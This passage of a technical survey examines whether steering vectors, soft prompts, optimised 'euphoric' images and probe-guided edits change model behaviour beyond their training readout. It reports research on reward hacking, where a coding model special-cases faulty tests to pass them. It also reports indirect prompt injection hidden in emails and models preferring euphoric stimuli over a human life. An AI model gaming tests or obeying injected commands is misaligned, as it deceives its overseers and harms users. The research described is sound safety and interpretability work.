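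When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect. The refusal vector must therefore have captured more than a letter, perhaps something about recognising or choosing a refusal from a list, but it still didn't make the models refuse. Swapping the letters can expose one kind of artifact, but it doesn't rule out others.

The refusal result is open to some doubt. One of the three judges recorded no change, which could happen if most replies were already at one end of the scale, and Panickssery and colleagues had found that their refusal vector did shift GPT-4's ratings of free text. But Raj's separately built vectors also increased sycophancy and not refusal, so the pattern isn't limited to one set of vectors.

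### Training on correct final answers

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors on the answer itself rather than on an answer letter, using an arithmetic game called ChainSearch. Given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the player has to make 425 using each number at most once. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out its attempts, mark where it backtracks and finish with an expression such as (10 × 50) − 75. It solved about 71% of new problems.

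They then used gradient descent to find vectors that raised the teacher-forced likelihood of the tokens in a correct final expression, with the model's own earlier working held fixed. Where the model had reached a wrong answer, they took a correct expression from a search algorithm and scored it after the faulty working.

For the held-out readout, the steered model had to solve 256 new problems from the beginning. The best optimised vectors on attention heads changed 5 answers from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. If steering were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time. Vectors made by averaging the difference between correct and incorrect solutions did no better, with 5 answers improved and 4 worsened. One set of probe directions improved 3 answers and worsened 7. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers,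 mostly for the worse.

By the end of the working, probes on the hidden states could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94, but a direction that predicts correctness does not necessarily cause it.

It's less clear that the optimised vector is a readout-specific artifact in the strict sense, which requires a real gain on the trained readout. Nwadike and colleagues checked that the vector's direction had settled by the end of training, but the direction can settle even if the likelihood has risen only slightly. They also rescaled the vectors to length 1 before choosing a strength for the test. Restoring one vector's original length changed more answers, but it again worsened more answers than it improved.

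A more basic weakness is that the training objective rewards the vector for making the right expression likely after a failed search, which doesn't help the model search better. Since every problem has its own answer, one fixed vector would have to improve the search in general. The model may have no direction that does this, in which case a better choice of readout wouldn't have helped.

### From sentences to actions

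Gradient descent on token likelihoods has worked well elsewhere. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used it against reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Their coding tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where some of the tests contain deliberate errors. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, can pass these tests only by cheating, for example by writing special cases that return the wrong answers the tests expect.

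They adapted Dunefsky and Cohan's method to fit one vector to many examples. From transcripts of earlier runs, they collected 108 sentences in which the model committed itself to a hack. They trained the vector to make each of these less likely, and to make six replacements more likely, such as "I will not use a hack to pass the tests". The loss for a replacement is the formula given earlier. For a hacking sentence it is

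L⁻(v) = −Σ_k log(1 − p_v(y_k | x, y_{<k}))

Each completion adds max(0, L − 5)² to the total, so it stops influencing the vector once its loss L is below 5. Without this limit, training could keep lowering the loss on a few examples until the model's text became incoherent.

The vector was thus trained on the likelihood of short sentences and tested mainly on held-out measurements of what the model did. Meek and colleagues gave the model 30 impossible tasks twice each, with tools and up to 120 turns per run. Without steering, it cheated in 27% of runs. With the optimised vector added at any of three strengths, it never cheated in 60 runs, which puts the true rate below about 4%. Honest submissions rose from 60% to between 88% and 95%. The steered model solved 72% to 82% of the versions with correct tests, compared with 75% without steering, so it hadn't simply stopped trying.

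This may have worked where the ChainSearch vectors failed for several reasons. Qwen writes its plan in its reasoning and then acts on it, so a vector that changes the plan has a good chance of changing the action, whereas the final expression in ChainSearch comes after the work is done. Qwen also already submitted honestly in most runs. Honest submission was easy to encourage by other means too, since adding rules against reward hacking to the prompt cut the cheating rate to 2%, and averaged vectors cut it to between 0% and 3%.

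The effect was weaker on a second dataset of ordinary written requests. The same vector lowered the hacking rate from 42% to 23%, while the share of degenerate replies rose from 4% to 11%. A new vector with replacement sentences that didn't mention submitting code gave 12% hacking and 6% degenerate replies at one strength. Meek and colleagues chose the strengths using 91 other prompts from the same dataset, so the judged replies weren't fully held out here.

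Meek and colleagues used a tool that lists the tokens a direction most promotes. For the averaged hacking direction, it listed words such as "trick" and "disguise", but for the optimised vectors it listed mostly numerals, punctuation and unrelated words, which gave little indication of the optimised vector's success.

### Vectors made from whole texts

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) made averaged vectors without using answer letters. For each property they wanted to control, they wrote 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property, and averaged the hidden states at the last token. They added the vectors while models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and scored the summaries with automatic classifiers.

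Topic, sentiment and readability moved in the intended direction across thirteen models. In Llama 1B's news summaries, for example, the mean sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering in the other direction lowered it to −0.30 and −0.55. The summaries were a different kind of text from the training pairs, so these results are good evidence that the steering transfers.

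Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2, where the text began to break down. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason for the small effect. At high strengths, their models also invented facts to fit the target sentiment, and eventually repeated words associated with it. A classifier may well score a string of cheerful words as very positive, so free text needs to be checked for quality as well as for the target property.

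In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range of targets, with averaged vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built the vectors from hidden states recorded on prompts for a behaviour and prompts for its opposite, and GPT-4.1 rated the steered replies from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly better than the 87.9 for prompting the same model to play the part. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Adding a single vector may be able to shift a tendency but not supply the facts of someone's life.

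The steered replies had high trait scores, but they were also less relevant to the question than prompted replies. Averaged over all the behaviours, they scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting.

Clear separation between a model's hidden states for positive and negative A/B examples is weak evidence that the resulting steering vector will change what the model writes in free text. On 36 sets of two-choice questions, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors worked more reliably when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. But Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and rated trait expression across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). The two studies measured separation differently and used different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

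## Soft prompts and optimised images

Researchers can train a soft prompt, as they can a steering vector, using only a choice between two letters. They can optimise text or the pixels of an image in the same way. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, the effects extended well beyond the choice of letter, but there is a dispute about what the model's other answers measured.

### Training vectors in place of words

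A soft prompt adds L trainable vectors to the input's embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the loss as

ℓ(p; D) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [loss(M(p + x), y)]

Here p is the soft prompt, p + x is p joined to the embedded input x, M is the frozen model, y is the target output and D is the set of training examples. Gradient descent adjusts only p. If y is the hospital's cautious letter, the loss again falls only when that letter becomes more probable.

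The loss also has no term for the vocabulary, so the vectors can drift away from those of real words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that a model receives only token embeddings during its own training. Its behaviour in the space between them may therefore be erratic. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that vectors from outside the vocabulary can change a network's activations in ways that no real tokens can. Such vectors can be effective even in untrained networks, which have no learned concepts. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a soft prompt captures the model's concept of caution.

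Petrov and colleagues (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a soft prompt cannot change how a model divides its attention among the parts of the content. It can only push the output of an attention layer in a fixed direction, much as a steering vector would. This is enough to bring out or combine skills the model already has, but not to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

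### Nearest words can mislead

An obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to list the token closest to each of its vectors. Khashabi and colleagues tested how badly this could go wrong by adding a term that pulls the prompt towards an unrelated text:

ℓ'(p) = ℓ(p; D) + γ‖p − e‖² / L

The vectors e are the embeddings of the unrelated text, and γ sets the strength of the pull. Prompts were trained for five classification tasks in GPT-2 Large, using 62 texts that were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. The table gives averages for γ = 0.01.

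| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap between nearest words and unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A soft prompt could classify film reviews almost as well as before while the words nearest to its vectors formed the instructions for a different task. This was easier with larger models and longer prompts. With just four vectors, a prompt remained accurate only if the overlap between its nearest words and those instructions was below 60%.

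Khashabi and colleagues started each search at the embeddings of the unrelated text and showed that a working prompt exists close to almost any text. Ordinary training seems to produce soft prompts elsewhere, as Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from natural language. In both cases, the nearest words are a poor guide to what a soft prompt does, and both teams warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate a model unnoticed.

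### Soft prompts as a test, and in translation

More recent work treats the power of soft prompts as useful for safety testing. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, argues that a failed hand-written prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, and that evaluators should search for a better prompt by gradient descent. Nordby measures how close a model M is to a behaviour by the smallest number n of vectors that brings the loss on examples D down to a threshold T:

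C(M, D, T) = min {n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T}

Nordby tried this on Pythia, a family of small language models. In the version with 410 million weights, the loss for repeating a nine-token string fell from 15.46 without a soft prompt to 2.82 with one vector, 0.557 with 16 and 0.0023 with 64. Soft prompts didn't improve the prediction of ordinary text from the models' training data, as expected for a task they had already been trained on so heavily.

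Repeating a string is a convenient case because achieving a low loss on the string is almost the same as repeating it. If Nordby had scored a dangerous capability by a single answer letter, a short distance could mean either that the capability is easy to elicit or only that the model is easy to steer towards that letter.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, tried to recover a soft prompt's meaning in words. They used 539 tasks to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn a soft prompt of 20 vectors into a written instruction. They then translated soft prompts for other tasks and gave the resulting instructions to the original model. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct output. The translations scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for an earlier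 method.

Poor translation probably explains only a small part of this gap. The translations did nearly as well as the original task descriptions, which scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Most of the soft prompts' advantage must come from something a task description leaves out, perhaps the exact form of the expected answers.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to name the task, not to explain how the soft prompt solves it. It would therefore be poor at detecting artifacts. If the hospital's soft prompt only favoured the letter B, such a translator might still render it as "choose the cautious answer", because the engineers would describe the task that way.

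### Choosing between experiences

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained inputs on forced choices and then looked at other measurements. The team, led from the Center for AI Safety, studies what it calls functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The team takes no position on whether models are conscious.

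Their main measurement shows a model two experiences, such as transcripts of conversations laid out as if the model had taken part. It then asks which one "made you more happy / less sad" and accepts only A or B. From many such answers, Ren and colleagues estimate a mean utility μ and a spread σ for every experience. In a standard model of this type, the probability of choosing experience i over experience j is

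P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They then optimised new inputs to win these comparisons and called the results "euphorics". For text, they used reinforcement learning to write strings that a model prefers in a hypothetical comparison. One string for Qwen 2.5 72B lists pleasant things such as "smell of just-baked bread". In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric string over saving a human life. They also made euphoric soft prompts, and "dysphorics" that minimise the same score.

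The images started as random noise, and gradient descent adjusted their pixels, as in attacks that fool image classifiers. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, reports that an image's utility for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B rose from about −2 to 4.5 over 500 steps, passing that of the best natural image at around step 75. The finished images look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces.

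Ren and colleagues report that euphorics also shifted self-ratings and the sentiment of replies, although the training signal came only from forced choices. The figures below are from the walk-through, and most are for images.

| Readout | Closeness to the training signal | Result with euphorics |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking among 644 text descriptions | Same kind of comparison | Images ranked above 97–100% of the descriptions |
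| AI Wellbeing Index, the share of conversations that aren't confidently negative | Derived from the same wellbeing measures | 79.3% to 96.3% |
| Self-rated happiness, 1 to 7 | Different answer format, similar question | 5.3 to 6.5 |
| Sentiment of open-ended replies | No question about preference | Up by 0.48 |
| 100 rounds of choosing among four unlabelled options | A choice, but learned by trial and error | Euphoric option chosen 61%, 82% and 78% of the time in three models (25% by chance) |
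| Compliance with unsafe requests, with images as reward or threat | A different behaviour | Usually changed by under 5 percentage points |

The self-ratings rose by 1.2 points out of a possible 1.7. The walk-through gives no scale for the sentiment figure, so its size is hard to judge. Ren also told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that a euphoric image makes a model less likely to end a conversation, which would be a change in behaviour.

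Compliance with unsafe requests changed least of the readouts, possibly because safety training outweighs the model's preferences there. Scores on five capability benchmarks didn't fall noticeably, so the images weren't simply confusing the models. An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, so the pixels evidently exploit something specific to that model. Within that model, though, the effect extends far beyond whether it answers A or B. Unlike the hospital's soft prompt, the euphorics are therefore not specific to one readout.

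### The sentence around the soft prompt

An attempt to copy the soft-prompt experiment produced what looks like an artifact. In *The Week Outcry Woke Up*, the developer micahbornfree describes training eight vectors for a small chatbot that runs on a phone. On the fifth attempt, the soft prompt won every comparison in the held-out test set but didn't raise the wellbeing index on twenty conversations.

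The vectors were in the system message, after the words "Your activist worldview, encoded as an internal state, is". For the sixth attempt, micahbornfree changed these words to "Your current state is", which matched the wording of the question about the model's state. A new soft prompt was then trained with the same data and settings, and the index rose from 0.85 to 0.95.

The evidence is thin because each wording had only one training run, and on twenty conversations the rise would be from 17 to 19. By the sixth attempt, micahbornfree had also seen the index and revised the soft prompt in response, so the index was no longer held out. The two soft prompts pointed in almost unrelated directions, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' steering vectors were also dissimilar and still transferred.

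If the wording does matter, self-ratings may rise because the model treats the soft prompt as a description of itself. According to micahbornfree, Ren and colleagues introduced their own soft prompt with "Your consistent internal state is". The vectors that follow might act much as the word "joyful" would in the same place, and the model would then answer questions about its state accordingly.

Another experiment makes this more plausible. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, kmaherx trained soft prompts to fill a slot in a sentence, such as the place after an imperative verb. The model could then describe the soft prompt's instruction in English, whereas a soft prompt placed in front of the text had only influenced the output in a general way. A useful control would be to tell the model in a system message, in ordinary words, that it is happy. If this moved the same readouts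 by similar amounts, their agreement would mostly reflect the model's tendency to go along with a description of itself.

### What the readouts have in common

Ren and colleagues take the joint movement of their measures as evidence that they reflect "a shared underlying construct". Something probably is shared, since optimisation that affected only the A/B answer wouldn't have changed the sentiment of replies. In the linear model used earlier, the optimisation has found a direction u that affects several readouts. But the experiment doesn't show that u is wellbeing. An image that a model interprets as kittens and smiling faces may fill the context with pleasant content. That could make the model prefer the image, report happiness and write cheerful text, without any state that is good or bad for the model.

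Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes a broader version of this objection. A philosopher who worked on the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, Williams asks whether language models have functional valence. By this he means states that do the causal work of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model experiences them consciously. He grants that Ren and colleagues found states that vary in sign and strength and respond systematically to the input. However, other kinds of state would also fit the results:

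- A preference can motivate a choice without any pleasure in the outcome.
- A value judgement can rank a cure for cancer above a fraudulent insurance claim, just as a calm chess player can follow the state of a game without feeling much about it.
- A belief about feelings can be false, so a model could consistently report happiness that it doesn't have.
- In role-play, a model would keep track of how its character feels, as an actor does.

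Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, also raised with Gioino the possibility that a model is representing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation.

To tell these apart, Williams wants evidence that valence has the effects in models that it has in people and animals, such as making them seek more or less of an experience and biasing their attention, memory and judgement. In the closest test, models had a tool for ending the conversation. They used it more in conversations with low utility, but the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might also end those conversations and call them sad without feeling anything.

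Williams adds that no counterpart to this experiment let a model ask for more of a good experience. The repeated-choice test partly does this, since the models kept returning to the euphoric images. But an ordinary preference would produce the same choices, so the test can't distinguish preference from pleasure.

The two main verbal readouts may also share a flaw, because both assume that the model has feelings. The forced choice asks which experience made the model happier, and the self-rating asks "How happy did the above experience make you feel". Williams suggests this assumption could prompt the model to play a character who has feelings. A euphoric that made the character more cheerful would then raise both scores.

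Across 42 models, the correlation between self-ratings and pairwise choices averaged 0.47, so each measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. That is modest for two questions about the same experiences in nearly the same words, although a coarse seven-point scale would lower the correlation somewhat. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. Even a very high correlation wouldn't rule out that a model is playing a part, because it could do so consistently.

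*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gives the best reason to worry about this. It found that models' stated preferences matched their behaviour reasonably well, but that their ratings of their own welfare were inconsistent across equivalent prompts. According to Dataconomy, the ratings changed dramatically when the researchers asked for the answer in a Python code block or for a flower emoji after every word. Yet under each of these instructions, a model's answers agreed with one another. A set of verbal readouts can therefore be coherent, and change together, without tracking a state that persists when the format changes.

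Measurements from inside the model help only to a degree. In twelve open-weight models, Ren and colleagues trained probes that predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The hidden states therefore contain the relevant information before anyone asks about happiness. But a probe could read a value judgement there just as well, and Williams notes that the team didn't steer the models along the probe's direction to test whether it affects their behaviour.

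*A J-space based metric for model valence* instead counts words linked to flourishing or distress in a model's internal representations. In its preliminary results, Gemma's self-reports were more positive than this measure, and Mistral's were more negative. Self-reports may therefore be biased differently in different models.

Whether the models feel anything matters little to the question of transfer. An intervention trained on forced choices also changed self-ratings, free text and repeated choices, which shows that such training can change more than the answer letter. Calling the result an improvement in wellbeing requires more evidence. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, ask that a state also predict behaviour outside the setting that induced it.

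One candidate for such a test is to let the model change its own state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which found that models do not report pain states injected into them, has the model choose between a button that relieves its pain and one that does nothing. In some versions, the relief button also deletes the user's files, which gives the model a reason not to press it. But the prompt tells the model that it is in pain, and the model presses a button by answering with one word. A soft prompt trained on forced choices could influence that word directly, so a tool call, with no mention of feelings in the prompt, would be a more independent measure.

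## Edits guided by a probe

Researchers can use a probe to choose how to edit a hidden state, as well as to measure what the state contains. Because the edit is chosen to change the probe's score, that score nearly always moves as intended. But a different probe may not detect the change, and the model's behaviour may stay the same.

### From a probe to an edit

To build a probe for urgency, the hospital's engineers would run the model on cases that doctors have labelled as urgent or not urgent, and record one hidden state h for each. Without changing the model, they would then fit a weight vector w and a number b so that

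P(urgent | h) = σ(w·h + b)

is high for the urgent cases and low for the others. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns a score into a probability. This is a linear probe. For a nonlinear probe, the engineers would replace w·h + b with a small neural network.

One kind of edit pushes the hidden state until the probe changes its answer. For a linear probe, the shortest change that produces a chosen score s is

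h′ = h + (s − w·h − b) w / |w|²

For a nonlinear probe, researchers can take many small gradient steps from h towards the answer they want.

Another kind of edit removes what the probe can read. Setting s = b gives the formula for projecting out a linear probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

Since w·h′ is now 0, the probe gives every patient the same probability, σ(b).

With a linear probe, both edits change h only along w, the direction that separated the labelled cases. Fitting the probe doesn't test whether later layers respond to that direction, or whether other directions also carry information about urgency.

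### Erasing what one classifier can read

Much of the evidence on removal comes from attempts to make text classifiers and word vectors fairer by hiding gender, race or age.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while trying to remove from its hidden states any trace of whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, their proxy for race. During training, a second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the dialect from the hidden states, and the network's weights changed to make it fail. Once the adversary was down to chance, they froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its hidden states. The new classifier beat chance, and its accuracy was higher still, at 59.7%, on tweets not used in training. A classifier reached 64.5%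 on a network trained without an adversary, so the adversary had removed some of the information. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries removed more, but none removed all of it. More generally, training a model's weights against a detector can remove the signal that the detector reads without removing the behaviour.

Word vectors gave a similar result. Other researchers had removed a gender direction, based on differences such as "he" minus "she", from the vectors of supposedly neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that "nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without using labels, and the clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time. They also trained a new classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested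 it on 4,000 others. Accuracy fell from 98.3% before the removal, but was still far above chance.

One remedy is to repeat the projection. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) projected out one linear classifier's direction, trained a new classifier on what was left, and continued this way for 35 rounds. Linear classifiers then did no better than chance at telling male-biased from female-biased words, and the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also failed. A small neural network could still tell the words apart, so anyone who had repeated only Gonen and Goldberg's check would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

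*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to nonlinear classifiers. It used kernels, functions that compare two vectors and let a linear method use their nonlinear features. Erasure with one kernel gave some protection against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, but a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender 98% of the time.

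The table compares the measurement that each removal targeted with one that it didn't. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Study | Targeted measurement | New measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | Adversary: 49.0% | New classifier of the same design: 56.0% |
| Gonen and Goldberg | Projection on the gender direction: zero | Kernel classifier: 88.9% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, repeated projection | Linear classifier: 49.3% | Small neural network: 85.0% |
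| Ravfogel and colleagues, polynomial kernel | Same kernel and settings: 59% | Small neural network: 97% |

Even if a classifier can still recover gender after an edit, the original model may not use the remaining information, so these tests may be stricter than a test of behaviour. Some other measurements did improve. In the kernel experiments, a standard measure of how strongly male and female names were associated with science and the arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74. Linear erasure reduced it as much as any kernel did. When a classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies using the hidden states of the language model BERT, repeated projection roughly halved the gender gap, from 0.184 to 0.095. This gap is the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier identifies their profession correctly.

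### What LEACE guarantees

Repeated projection can take dozens or hundreds of directions out of a hidden state, along with useful information. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out the smallest change that defeats every linear probe. They prove that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the formula

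r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

Here E[h] is the average hidden state, and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled states vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept such as urgency, P picks out at most one direction.

Other classifiers may still tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose that, along one direction, every non-urgent case has the value 0, while 90% of urgent cases have −1 and 10% have 9. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from this direction. But a nonlinear probe could separate the groups perfectly, and ranking the cases from low to high would put a random urgent case ahead of a random non-urgent one 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured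 by AUC, when the averages are equal.

The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, not the groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be unrecoverable across all professions but recoverable among nurses. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from the biographies' hidden states, the gender gap in predicting professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased states. It probably rose because the gap compares women and men within each profession, where their average hidden states can still differ.

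Erasure can greatly change a language model's output. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions had no effect, so the model evidently relied on something they had removed. However, an older method that also prevents linear probes from detecting parts of speech raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it destroyed more unrelated information. A big change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an edit was precise. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts that measure whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

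### Independent probes as judges

A probe that guided an edit is a poor judge of it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore trained separate "validation probes" on data that the guiding probes had never seen. They scored each edit on two measures:

- Completeness is 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal), where P_after is the validation probe's answer after the edit, P_goal is the answer that a perfect edit would produce, and δ is the distance between the two distributions. For erasure, they rescale δ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.
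- Selectivity is 1 − δ(P_before, P_after)/m for a property that the edit should leave alone, where m is the largest change possible.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either of them is low.

The test used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted whether the subject, "boy", was singular or plural, and were supposed to leave the grammatical number of "keys" alone. These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

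| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: gradient push against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: erasure against a linear adversary | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as repeated projection, so the difference between them comes from pushing instead of erasing. However, the low scores for erasure may be partly due to the validation probes. Subjects of English sentences are always either singular or plural, so these probes were never trained on hidden states with this information missing. The ranking also depends on depth. In layers 1 to 9, gradient pushes against nonlinear probes were more reliable than AlterRep.

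Canby and colleagues then tested whether the edits changed which verb BERT chose. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time at most of the strengths tested. Across methods, more complete edits generally had a larger effect on its choice of verb. This is encouraging for independent probes, but the behavioural test covered only the last layer. That layer's output goes straight into word prediction, so a probe and the model's behaviour are more likely to agree there than in earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to the much larger Llama 3 8B.

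Even an edit that fully changes a probe's output can miss the copy of the information that the model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) looked for such copies in versions of BERT. The researchers split each 768-number hidden state in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. In a version trained to answer questions, the estimates were 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) for the two halves and 2.8 for the whole state, so either half alone held nearly all of the information about depth.

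A hidden state can hold several copies of the same information, so a probe could rely on one copy and the model on another. Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the hidden state at each step of the probe's training, so that the probe had to use every copy. They then used the probes to edit the hidden states of a question-answering model as it answered ambiguous questions such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" Earlier work had found that edits to the grammatical structure didn't affect the model's answers. Edits guided by the new probes had clear effects, even though these probes were worse than ordinary ones at reading the structure.

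They also used the probes to push hidden states towards the correct structure, which improved the model's answers to 288 difficult questions. But in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. The models may not use grammatical structure for this task, but Tucker and colleagues' earlier results make it hard to rule out that they use another copy of that structure, which the probes missed.

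### Readable but hard to control

Several 2026 experiments compare a probe's accuracy at one place in a model with the effect of an edit there. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new input. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the examples identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the model was doing. Replacing that state with the average state from a different task didn't make the model switch to that task at any of the 28 layers. Setting the state to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce the model's accuracy either, so its answers evidently didn't depend on that state.

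Replacing the states at all the example tokens at once at layer 8 made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials for one pair of tasks, writing a word in capitals and repeating a word. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Success depended heavily on the format of the answers. States from the capitals task had no effect on prompts for the same task with a full stop after each answer, so the edit may have transferred a template for the answer more than the task itself.

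These edits swapped in average hidden states without guidance from the probe, so they don't test the probe's direction. But they do show that high probe accuracy at a position is weak evidence that an edit there will work.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested probe directions in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points during training. From the first point, step 1,000, the probes detected the target property almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured how much this raised the right answer's logit relative to that of its closest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. In four of the other five, the edit made the right answer less likely.

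The early failures aren't surprising, because the largest model's own answer scores were barely better than chance at first (AUC 0.52). The probe must have picked up something in the prompts that the model wasn't yet using to answer. By the end of training the model's AUC had risen to 0.91, but the edit still had no detectable effect. Stronger edits didn't help. But Xun tested only one direction at one place in each model, and the noise in the largest model's measurements (0.033 logits) was twice the largest effect in any model (0.016), so small effects in that model would have gone unnoticed.

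Whether an edit works can depend on the depth of the layer where it is made. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model reads while working, such as an email. They trained probes to tell whether a command was an instruction to follow or data to process. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.92 even when cues such as quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer.

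One experiment edited hidden states along the difference between their averages for instructions and for data. It paired requests that needed a weather tool with requests that needed a calculator, and copied only the coordinate along this direction from one run to the other. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of choices, while copying the rest of the hidden state changed 4% to 7%. Both requests in a pair were instructions, so a direction that separated only instructions from data should hardly distinguish them. In later layers, the direction probably also carries information about which tool to use.

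Yu and colleagues have better evidence from attacks. Pushing hidden states back along the direction at layer 24 reduced successful attacks from 46% to 26% without lowering accuracy on harmless tasks. In a separate test with six tools, the model's use of malicious arguments in its tool calls fell from 88.2% to 12.4%, while its accuracy on harmless arguments fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%. They had estimated the direction from labelled text and measured the result in actions, so the effect transferred from one to the other. The ChainSearch directions, by contrast, predicted correct answers but didn't produce them. Together, these results suggest that a direction a probe can read may or may not control behaviour.

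### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can also have the intended effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda analyse this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the source of the earlier example with three hidden units. They copy one direction v, of length 1, from run A into run B:

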